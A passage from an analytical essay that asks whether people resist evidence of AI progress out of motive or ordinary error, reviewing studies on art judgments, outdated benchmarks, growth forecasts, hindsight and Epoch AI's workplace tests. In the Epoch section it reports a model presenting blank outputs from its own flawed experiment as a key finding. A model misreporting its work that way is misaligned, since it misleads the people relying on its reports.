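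The participants with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, against 60% for those with the highest opinion. AI pictures made up 52% of the set, so the group with the lowest opinion picked them almost as often as someone choosing at random would have. This group was also more likely to believe that a human had made the AI picture they chose. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a human had made it.

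Chen and colleagues describe several processes that could produce this pattern, but they cannot fully separate them with their data. People may enjoy a picture more because they already think a person made it, or they may find it so moving that they conclude a person must have made it. Some quality of the picture, such as an impression of intention, may affect both judgments, or people may want their answers to be consistent. A reanalysis of an experiment with poems gives some support to the idea that people infer human authorship from quality, or at least shows that the order of the questions doesn't explain the pattern. In that experiment, 230 people rated each poem before they guessed its author. With each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say "human", although on average they rated the AI poems higher.

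If people do infer a human author from quality, they are relying on an outdated belief about what machines can do, and the inference makes that belief harder to correct. A critic who loves an AI picture and concludes that a person painted it has counted strong evidence against her view of AI art as evidence for human art. She would make this mistake even if she had no wish to keep humans special and hoped that machines would learn to paint.

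### Judging an argument by its author

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied an ability closer to those disputed in language models. They asked 129 students at a Chinese university to score the logical argumentation of two short texts about critical thinking among Chinese children, on a scale from 1 to 5. Baidu's model Wenxin Yiyan wrote one, which was clearly structured but cited invented evidence. A student wrote the other, which was vivid and fluent but opinionated and logically weak. Nobody told the participants who or what wrote each text, but about nine in ten guessed correctly when asked.

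The human text scored higher on average. Students who had first heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument gave the human text 3.78 and the AI text 3.46, while students without the lecture gave them 4.20 and 3.56. One participant wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." Those who preferred the human text tended to call it coherent and overlook its weak logic, while those who preferred the AI text believed its invented studies were real.

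The researchers then repeated the exercise with 233 volunteers, who also answered 23 questions about AI writing. Opinions about AI's logic predicted the gap between the two scores better than opinions about its style, creativity or efficiency did. Cun and colleagues conclude that preconceived views of whether machines can think shape how people judge what machines write, and they trace those views to human-centred thinking.

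The experiment doesn't support that strong a claim. A student who has read many poorly argued AI essays will reasonably expect another one and interpret an unclear passage accordingly. The effect could also run the other way. Participants scored the texts before giving their opinion of AI writing, so finding the AI text illogical could have lowered their reported opinion of AI's logic. Even the direction of the main result is unclear. In the published averages, volunteers who scored the AI text higher had a lower opinion of AI's logic than those who scored it lower (3.46 against 3.76). Unless the column labels are swapped, this is the opposite of the study's conclusion.

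Surveys about human uniqueness have a different weakness. *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025) found that people who believe strongly in human uniqueness are less willing to use generative AI, although emotional reactions to it mattered more. The paper interprets this correlation as a motivated effort to preserve human superiority. But unwillingness to use AI doesn't necessarily reflect doubt about its capabilities, since people refuse tools for many reasons, including thinking they work too well.

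The most direct claim that people deny AI's abilities comes from *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a conference poster from May 2026. It reports ten studies on people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum. According to the abstract, this belief makes people feel that AI threatens human identity, and they respond partly with "competence denial". The effect is stronger when AI is superior at the task and weaker when the task is dangerous.

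Those two details matter more than the number of studies. If people were only applying a prior, superior performance by the AI should make them deny its competence less. And few people want to keep dangerous work for humans, so if the denial came from a wish to keep work for humans, it should be weaker for dangerous tasks. The poster is promising but preliminary evidence, because its abstract does not report how the studies measured competence denial or how large the effects were. People who see AI as a rival may also have other beliefs about it that affect how they judge its competence.

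The accusation of bias remains popular. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a 2026 commentary in *Nature* in which the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the philosopher David Danks and two co-authors argue that today's systems are generally intelligent. They say the conclusion is straightforward once people clear up some confusions and avoid "anthropocentric biases". They may be right, but a judgment that AI is not generally intelligent is not evidence of the bias that is supposed to explain it.

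### Livelihood and professional standing

Turing's remark about intellectual people has a modern version in a 2026 essay by Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of professors and students at Boston University that includes the philosopher Joshua May. They argue that many academics, writers and artists accept weak arguments against AI because the technology threatens them. Professors receive term papers that students did not write, freelancers lose commissions, and people whose status depends on scarce knowledge may lose that status as the knowledge becomes easy to obtain. Commentators supply them with arguments in return for attention. Kumar and colleagues repeat the psychologist Paul Bloom's comparison that asking academics about ChatGPT is like asking taxi drivers about Uber.

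Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a motive doesn't refute an argument, and they answer the critics' arguments separately. They also concede that professors know more than most people about the institutions AI is supposed to be damaging, and that it can be rational to adopt a criticism because people you respect endorse it. But their evidence is their own observation of academic life, and they give no data on whether people who feel threatened by AI judge models differently.

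Of the three arguments the essay discusses, only one is about capability, namely that language models are too unreliable for serious intellectual work. The others concern the environment and copyright. The essay also claims that models left to themselves are "incapable of cutting-edge research or writing". The group was arguing against the bias of its own profession at the time, so it would be odd to attribute that claim to professional self-interest.

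Bloom's comparison suggests another difficulty. Taxi drivers opposed Uber because it could do their job of getting people to the airport. A technology threatens someone's livelihood only if it is good enough to replace them, so a person who fears for her job has already rejected much of the limit claim. An illustrator who wants protection from image generators has good reason to emphasise how capable they are. The motive could therefore push people's beliefs in either direction, and nobody can say which without measuring it.

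There is little evidence on whether motives shape beliefs about AI capabilities, and it offers mixed support at best. Superforecasters predicted an earlier date than other groups did for AI to match them at forecasting, and Litt conceded his bet about AI mathematics early. These people had something to lose and accepted the unwelcome conclusion anyway. But they are unusually practised at stating their beliefs precisely, so they may not be typical of people who feel threatened by AI.

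### Fear of what capable AI would imply

Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed the methods behind current AI, gives a first-hand account of this motive in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He describes reading a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019. He understood its argument that people might lose control of very capable systems, but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way", reassured in part by the argument that human-level AI was probably decades to centuries away.

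When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Yoshua Bengio immediately looked for its failures, and he took its incoherent answers as evidence that it was still far from deliberate reasoning. Within a month or two he was impressed by how well it did otherwise, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress at reasoning. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He writes that researchers find it painful to think their work may be destructive, and that human nature leads them to take comfort in reassuring arguments.

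In this account, believing that human-level AI is centuries away benefits the believer by making its dangers someone else's problem. But Bengio is mainly explaining why he neglected the risks, and he also bases the long estimate on the systems in his laboratory, which were so incompetent compared with people that it was hard to feel a threat. He had argued in his own papers that current methods lacked ingredients for deliberate reasoning, and had spent more than two years on an approach that might supply them. Looking for ChatGPT's failures in reasoning was a natural test of that view, whatever he hoped to find.

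He also changed his mind quickly once he had used a better model, so if the wish for a comfortable conclusion had been sustaining his earlier estimate, it did not do so for long. He could not easily tell how much the wish had mattered, since on Kunda's account people don't notice such influences.

Experiments have mostly tested whether beliefs about AI's capabilities cause fear, rather than whether fear shapes those beliefs. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) found in survey experiments that describing AI as more autonomous led people to see it as more harmful. Turing's objection needs a further step, in which worried people persuade themselves that AI lacks the capability that worries them. Testing this would require varying how frightening a capability is while keeping the evidence for it the same.

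### Opposition to AI and to the companies that build it

Kumar and colleagues think that anger at technology companies made economic worries worse, particularly after many chief executives aligned themselves with President Trump in 2024 and 2025. In some circles, they say, opposing AI now signals moral seriousness, and anyone who disagrees can expect to be attacked by many people at once. This resembles Kahan and colleagues' explanation of their results on gun control, but it can apply to AI only if opinions about capability have become a sign of group membership. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow political divisions. We can't infer their opinions about capability from those beliefs, because a person can expect AI to wreck the economy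 either because it is capable or because it isn't.

Two German experiments tested opposition to AI against performance data, and they are the nearest thing so far to a test of motive for capability beliefs. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, adapted the kind of table that Kahan and colleagues had used. They first measured people's attitudes to AI and their support for stricter regulation. Then each person saw the results of an invented evaluation and said which of two systems had performed better. The version about parking permits looked like this:

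| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

In one version, the clerks had more satisfied customers, but the AI had the higher satisfaction rate, 83% against 78%. Half of the versions reversed the numbers, so that the clerks did better. Other participants saw the same figures with the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The first experiment, with 1,692 people, used parking permits. The second, with 2,464, covered the safety of self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend.

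With neutral labels, attitudes to AI made no difference to how well people read the table. With the AI label, they made a large one:

| Subject | Effect of attitudes to AI | Effect of views on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | About 20 points more correct answers when the result was very welcome, and over 20 fewer when it was very unwelcome | No clear effect |
| Self-driving cars | Similar in size | Slight, and uncertain |
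| Predicting reoffending | Fewer correct answers when the result was unwelcome, no gain when it was welcome | Up to 15 points fewer correct answers when the result was unwelcome |

Support for stricter regulation, the explicitly political measure, had a weak and inconsistent effect, while general feelings about AI had a consistent one. This is some evidence that beliefs about AI's capabilities had not become a marker of political identity in Germany by then. It is also good evidence that people misread plain figures about AI in line with what they already thought of it. A difference in numerical skill between AI's supporters and critics can't explain the misreading, because the neutral tables showed no such pattern.

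However, the neutral labels do not rule out prior beliefs as an explanation. Hemesath and Tepe define motivated reasoning broadly enough to include cases where existing beliefs keep people from reading evidence correctly, whether or not a wish is involved. Their attitude scale mixes feelings, such as finding AI sinister, with beliefs, such as expecting AI to make errors. An honest reader who is unsure of her arithmetic would also produce much the same results.

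Suppose that such a reader gets a table like this right 60% of the time, which is about what these participants managed. She thinks it 80% likely that any evaluation would favour the clerks. She looks at the numbers, and they seem to favour the AI. The probability that they really do is:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 27%

She should therefore distrust her own reading and answer "the clerks", which is wrong. With neutral labels she has no expectation, so she should trust her reading, and her opinion of AI will not affect her answer. Even if she hoped the AI had won, the experiment would still classify her as someone who reasons towards the conclusion she wants.

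### A design that would isolate the motive

No published study appears to have assigned people a wish about what AI can do, held their beliefs constant, and measured how they treat evidence about its abilities. The methods for such an experiment exist, since Klein and Kunda assigned wishes at random in their trivia game and Thaler found a question to which prior beliefs make no difference.

Researchers could recruit people for paid training in one of two unfamiliar jobs, such as transcribing old handwriting or sorting photographs of insects, and randomly assign half to each. They would tell the trainees that a few weeks of well-paid work in their assigned job will follow, but only if a language model turns out not to do that job well enough. Each group would then want the model to be bad at its own job. Because the jobs are assigned at random, the two groups should not differ systematically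 beforehand in their opinion of AI, their politics or their attachment to human uniqueness.

After the training, each person gives a median guess for the model's score on a fresh test of each job. They then see a message saying the score is higher or lower than their guess, and judge how likely the message is to be true, as in Thaler's experiments. Training may teach people how hard a job is, so the two groups may honestly guess differently. But because each guess is a median, each person should still give either message a 50% chance of being true.

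Suppose the handwriting trainees give "higher" a 42% chance for handwriting and 50% for insects, and the insect trainees do the reverse. A low opinion of AI or a general distrust of good news about it couldn't explain this, because each group would trust good news about the other group's job. The remaining explanation would be that they wanted the model to fail at the work they had trained for. A third group, with guaranteed pay, should show a smaller gap or none.

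A second stage could test whether people change their standards after seeing a result. Before seeing the real scores, participants would write down the score that would convince them a model can do each job. They would then see a result above that score and say whether the test was fair and whether the model can do the job. Some people in every group will find faults in the test that they had not thought of, and some of those faults will be real. If motive matters, the handwriting trainees will find more faults in the handwriting test than the insect trainees do.

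Money for a few weeks of work is a weaker stake than a career or a belief about human nature, so a null result would not settle much about professors or artists. To test whether people are motivated by a belief in human uniqueness, researchers could describe the same test to some people as a measure of a deeply human gift and to others as a measure of a clerical skill. They would collect the guesses after giving the description, since the description may change what people honestly expect, and then use the messages as before.

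## What ordinary errors would produce the same resistance without any motive?

A person with no stake in AI can keep believing in a limit that models have passed. She may draw the wrong lesson from a failure, rely on a result that was true two years ago, misjudge how fast scores are rising, or forget what she used to expect. These errors can look like a refusal to learn, though an hour with a current model might correct some of them.

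### Judging machines by what people find hard

Someone who can't count the r's in "strawberry" is unlikely to pass a business-school course in operations management. ChatGPT failed at the counting but passed the course, as Dreyfuss and Raux note in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). They think people treat a machine's failure at an easy task as a worse sign than its failure at a hard one, a rule that works well for judging other people.

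Suppose half the pupils in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong pupils solve an easy problem 98% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time. Weak pupils solve them 80% and 15% of the time. A teacher who knows nothing else about a pupil should give him a 37.5% chance on a hard problem. Then she sees him fail an easy one. The probability that he is weak is now:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 91%

After a pupil fails an easy problem, his chance of solving a hard one falls to 19%, compared with 29% if he had failed a hard problem instead. The teacher is right to take the easy failure more seriously, but only because pupils who struggle with easy problems also struggle with hard ones.

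ChatGPT did not follow that pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux gave people and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT the same 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. ChatGPT got 82% right, and it did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT had done on particular problems, and 222 others to predict how a randomly chosen person had done. Both groups earned more for accurate predictions.

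| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for a random person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Prediction for ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual score | about 80% | about 80% |

People expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Each participant then saw how it had done on one more problem and revised a prediction. The estimates imply that a failure on a very easy problem lowered confidence by about 5 percentage points more than a failure on a hard one. A success on a very hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Judging ChatGPT's results by a problem's difficulty therefore produces both undue doubt and undue hope, and in this experiment it had more effect after successes.

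Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied a wider range of subjects. They showed people how an unnamed language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations about another, collecting 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their expectations. A statistical model fitted to the responses predicts that people will revise 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. For example, people probably won't change their view of how a language model would do on a complex chemistry question after it answers a basic question about colour correctly, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong.

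This asymmetry could help a belief in limits survive, because people would learn more readily from failures than from successes. But the percentages measure only how often people revise their beliefs, not how far, and the study's main result is about excessive trust. People who saw Llama-2 answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could do a sum, which it then got wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, people's expectations matched GPT-4 slightly less well than they matched any of the seven weaker models, because GPT-4's good answers had made people overconfident.

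Strange mistakes also put off real users. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that answered most other questions well. A chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, but only 39% of participants who saw the stranger kind chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind.

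People can easily misjudge the limits of language models if they judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for humans. In early 2023, GPT-4 got nearly all products of four-digit numbers wrong, though any patient adult can work them out on paper. This was an understandable but poor reason to doubt that language models would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad two years later.

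A wish to belittle AI should lower a person's estimates of a model's ability on every task, whereas this error lowers them for hard tasks and raises them for easy ones. Misplaced trust is therefore a sign of the error. Someone who doubts that a model can do advanced mathematics, but accepts its count of the entries in a long list without checking it, is probably making an honest mistake.

The error also shrinks when a machine seems less like a person. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants chose whether a person or an AI should attempt each of 60 problems, and saw the results. The AI solved 66% of the problems at every level. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, so the best plan was to give only the high-school problems to the AI. The AI was presented to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, and to others as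 a "black box". At the end, 55% of the Morgan group chose the best plan and 34% gave all the work to the AI. In the black-box group, 73% chose the best plan and 15% gave all the work to the AI. A logo doesn't change what anyone wants to be true, so the difference suggests that participants were mistakenly comparing the AI with people. But the groups had only 59 and 58 members, and in an earlier, larger sample the black-box presentation did not make the best plan more common.

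### Relying on old evidence

Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* describes how old evidence affects research. He uses "underclaiming" for scholarly claims that imply the best systems are less capable than they are. In 2017, for example, two researchers altered a reading test in a way that confused machines but not people, and the best system's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 on the same altered test, but in 2020 an award-winning paper still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

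Bowman then took a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models of the time. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and half examined only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Researchers could have applied most of the same methods to DeBERTa with little extra work. Bowman did not accuse them of bad faith. Careful analysis takes time, and researchers often choose older models so that they can reproduce earlier results.

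He also explained why people tend to keep citing old failures longer than old successes. Developers check that each new model can still do what the last one did, but they have less reason to retest what it failed at. Readers of the research therefore see new models' successes alongside old models' failures. The same probably applies on social media, where people share a screenshot of a ridiculous answer but not a correct answer to the same question a year later.

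Researchers also sometimes build a test entirely from questions that a particular model got wrong. That model then scores zero whatever else it can do, and similar models score badly too. Bowman proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

The delay has not gone away. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models and appeared between January 2022 and April 2026. They measured ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. In the median paper, the most capable model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of the test, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Few papers state when the tests took place, so the auditors usually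 assumed a date six months before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score, the gap was only 3.52 points. In the full set, the gap was growing by about four points a year. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested.

A smaller study, Gabashvili's *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026), measured the delay in days across 1,845 publications, many of them medical. In 2026, the newest model in the median publication was 531 days old, and 97% of publications for which she could identify a successor to that model appeared after the successor's release. Of the journal articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication, four in five had already been overtaken when the journal received them, so slow peer review was not the main cause.

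Gringras and Salahshoor describe how such delays could mislead someone with no motive to resist the evidence. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools or step-by-step reasoning, and write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor reads both and concludes that AI can't diagnose patients. The researchers reported what they found, and the doctor drew a reasonable conclusion from what she read. Someone who tried a free chatbot two years ago and has avoided chatbots since is in much the same position.

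How outdated her belief is depends on how long such limits last, which nobody seems to have measured directly, though benchmarks give some idea. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a case in which models went from nearly random answers to expert level on PhD-level science questions within 15 months. A typical paper tests a model that is already about 17 months old, so a paper reporting nearly random answers on those questions could have appeared after newer models had reached expert level.

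But that rise was unusually fast. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) analysed 60 benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that on 29 of them the leading models scored so similarly that the test could barely rank them. Among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 43%, so more than half still separated the best models. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) warns that age alone does not make a finding obsolete, and that a 20-day-old result can mislead if it rests on a badly described test. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so they can't say how many of the reported failures a better model would avoid.

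They did, however, run a test that bears on motive. If researchers picked weak models to make AI look bad, papers with negative conclusions should lag further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. The negative papers were 0.29 points closer to it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. This suggests that the causes are ordinary ones, such as cost and slow work, at least among researchers. The test doesn't rule out motive among readers, who may still choose which papers to remember.

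An obvious way to check whether someone is relying on old evidence is to let her pick a task and watch the best current model attempt it. If old evidence was the whole problem, a success should change her mind quickly, as a month or two of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 changed Bengio's. If she raises a new objection instead, motive may be the reason, but the objection may also be a good one.

### Misreading growth

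Someone who knows the current scores can still misjudge next year's. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. One reader sees a gain of two points and expects another two every six months, while another sees a doubling and expects the score to keep doubling. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the step from 2% to 4% is as large as the step from 10% to 20%.

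A score can't keep doubling for long, because it would soon pass 100%. A more realistic rule is to double the odds of a correct answer, which start at 2 to 98. At first this gives nearly the same results, but the score rises more slowly as it nears 100%.

| Time since the first score | Add two points | Double the score | Double the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 year | 6% | 8% | 8% |
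| 2 years | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 years | 14% | impossible | 57% |
| 4 years | 18% | impossible | 84% |

The linear reader expects models to reach 50% after twelve years, while the reader who doubles the odds expects it in less than three. Their forecasts barely differ for the first year, so early results will do little to correct the linear reader. She may even take these results as confirmation that progress is slow.

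Todd admits to this mistake. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score reached about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The odds of a correct answer were about 1 to 49 in late 2024. They rose about 34-fold by the end of 2025 and another 23-fold in the next nine months, so their growth rate was roughly steady.

Two intervals on one benchmark don't establish a law, and people mention FrontierMath partly because its scores rose so fast. Growth can stall, and then someone who expected a straight line will be closer to the truth. A low score may also be mostly noise. On a test with 50 questions, the difference between 2% and 4% is one correct answer, so it is risky to read it as a doubling.

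People also underestimate this kind of growth outside AI. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an invented pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years after the last figure. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000, but most people guessed far less.

Their experiment suggests a way to separate this error from motive. Researchers could show the same numbers to different groups, labeled as AI scores for some and as pollution levels or a savings balance for others. People who simply misread curves will guess too low whatever the label, whereas people who don't want AI to improve should guess even lower when the numbers are labeled as AI scores. Prior beliefs about AI could also produce that difference, so the test can give stronger evidence against motive than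 for it.

Another way to tell an ordinary error from a motivated one is to see whether an explanation helps. Todd says he had corrected the mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. But by then he had also corrected a mistake about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so the improvement can't be credited to the logarithm correction alone.

### Forgetting the surprise

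After a machine has done something, it can be hard to remember why anyone doubted that it would. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied this error in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He told some of them that one of the endings had happened, and didn't tell the rest how the war ended. Then he asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who hadn't, whichever ending it was. The ending they were told also affected which facts in the account they thought were important. Asking them to answer as if they did not know the ending made little difference.

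In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

The same thing could happen with a limit claim. Consider again the linguist who was 90% sure in early 2020 that no pure language model could learn to add. Suppose she would have given GPT-3's result a probability of 5% if she was right and 50% if she was wrong. Afterwards, she notices how many worked sums the training data must have contained. She now honestly believes that she would have given the result 40% even if the limit was real. Her odds become:

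9 × 0.40 / 0.50 = 7.2

She ends up 88% sure of the limit, when her original figures would have left her 47% sure. By her own earlier standards, she has resisted the evidence, yet she had no wish to protect the claim and sincerely thinks the result was unsurprising.

Hindsight can also make a solved task look as if it never needed intelligence. Once a computer has won at chess, the fixed rules and small board seem to be what mattered all along, and someone misled by hindsight will deny ever having thought otherwise. Hofstadter, by contrast, remembered his earlier view of chess and said he had changed it. Aaronson complains about people who claim that nobody ever denied AI could do what it has just done. Hindsight would explain that claim well, but so would dishonesty.

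Fischhoff's results show only that a person's memory of her earlier view is unreliable, so she may not notice that she has revised it. Her later view of a task may still be correct. Deep Blue, for example, did show that a machine can win at chess without general intelligence.

There seem to be no experiments on hindsight about AI. Santoro and Monin found that people did not value logic less after reading about AI's progress, which is weak evidence against the idea that abilities lose their status once machines have them. But the participants did not see a machine solve a particular task, and nobody asked them to recall an earlier opinion.

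The best sign of whether hindsight or a motive is at work is how someone reacts to her own dated prediction. If hindsight misled her, she should be surprised by what she wrote and accept that the result counts against it, whereas if she was protecting the claim, she will be more inclined to argue about the wording. Hindsight should also affect results that she welcomes or doesn't care about, much as it affected people with no side in a war in Nepal, so a sceptic misled by it will think that AI's failures were obvious in advance too.

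### Payment and one-sided mistakes

Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably separate honest mistakes from motivated ones. If someone makes fewer mistakes when paid, she could have done better all along, and either carelessness or a motive was holding her back. If the mistakes remain, they are more likely to be honest, since payment can't supply a method she lacks. But a motive may also remain, if extra effort just helps her build a better case for what she wants to believe. The mistakes in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment remained, but participants could earn only 10 cents for a prediction and 30 cents for a revised one. The researchers also cite experiments in which very large payments barely reduced errors in how people revise beliefs.

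Motive and error can also work together. Bowman thought that researchers who worry about harmful AI systems may be tempted to emphasise the systems' limitations to discourage their use. He warned that this could backfire, because a company that sees a system working will stop listening to people who say it doesn't. Such a researcher can cite a real failure from 2023 without looking for a newer result, although she would check the date carefully if the result made AI look good.

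A person's mistakes can all point the same way without a motive. While models are improving, old evidence nearly always makes them look worse than they are, and treating a rising curve as a straight line nearly always gives a forecast that is too low. An honest person who makes both mistakes can underestimate AI for years without once overestimating it. Her beliefs about other things that change quickly, and that she has no feelings about, are a fairer test of whether she has a motive. If she also quotes solar panel prices from ten years ago, her information is probably just out of date.

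## When is it reasonable to keep a claimed limit after a benchmark falls?

A person with up-to-date information and no stake in AI can still decide that a high score should barely change her mind. She may suspect that the model had seen the answers, that the test doesn't measure the ability it is named for, that people did the hardest part of the work, or that the model succeeded only because a computer could check every attempt. Any of these suspicions may be correct, but she could also use them to dismiss any result. It is easiest to tell honest doubt from an excuse when there is a record of what she expected.

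### The case for discounting a success

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A pupil who has memorised last year's paper can get full marks on it without knowing the subject. Developers train models on so much of the internet that the training data may include almost any public test. Games raise the same problem. Players have been writing about the card-based video game Slay the Spire for nearly a decade, so a model that wins at it may just be following their advice.

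Even a clean test may not measure what people think it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles about language-model benchmarks, discusses this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If a test of "intelligence" has little construct validity, a high score on it may be irrelevant or misleading. Weak tests are common. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in its latest reviews of eight benchmarks, Epoch AI verified one, called three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

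A test that looks demanding may also leave out the hard part. By early 2025, leading models did very well on mathematics contests in which a computer checked only their final number. Ivo Petrov and colleagues, in *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), then gave models the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs, and had experts grade the answers. One model scored about 25% and the rest scored under 5%. These results gave people good reason that spring to keep doubting that the earlier scores measured mathematical reasoning.

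Human help can make a model look more capable than it is. Marcus raised this about the Riemann proof, and people can also help before a test starts by writing the software around the model. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness, meaning the set of tools the model can use, and 99.9% with an especially powerful one. A sceptic can fairly give some of the credit for the higher score to whoever built the better tools.

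The last reason to keep a claimed limit is that the benchmark may only cover tasks where a computer can check the answer. On such tasks a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, and developers can train it by rewarding correct answers. Neither is easy in history or management, where a person has to read each attempt and may disagree with the next reader. Success in mathematics may therefore be weak evidence of ability in other work.

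A recent search for unusual elliptic curves supports this view. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians study the solutions where x and y are both fractions. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting solutions needed to find all the others. High-rank curves are extremely rare, but once someone finds one, a computer can confirm that the starting solutions are independent.

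Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank at least 29 in 2024. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff (2026) wrote in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude had beaten in days a record that took mathematicians years. By November, people working with AI had searched roughly ten billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32.

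The new curves can be read as evidence that AI is excellent at searching where a person has shown it to look. They all came from a technique Elkies introduced in 2006. In *Transformation* (2026), Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, the mathematician Andrej Dujella says AI is now a real participant in the search, but that a human constructed the geometric object behind these records two decades ago. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit, and Blair Butler, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, thinks settling the question would take a "genuine new idea". His collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that someone had a general method, but none appeared.

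### Epoch's test of real work

The best evidence for caution comes from Epoch AI, which tested whether models could do its own employees' jobs. In October, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about the same information as a new employee, and got one attempt with no human help. Staff graded the results by hand, to the standards they apply to each other.

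*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper still counts this as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. The models often failed because of poor judgment. For example, Astra ran a small experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the other models could do.

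Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models had looked better on benchmarks. Benchmark designers often calibrate tests against older models rather than people, the tests favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools do with pupils.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a new round with newer models, published in November. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. This is direct evidence that the index doesn't measure something that matters at work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. If a model can't tell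 which of its attempts is good, making a thousand won't help much where no computer can check the answer.

But a score of zero tasks passed makes AI look less capable than it is. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The pass mark also hides improvement. Anthropic's leading model went from 65% in the October round to 82% in November, a large rise if the rounds are comparable, but the number of tasks passed stayed at zero.

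### The discounts are claims too

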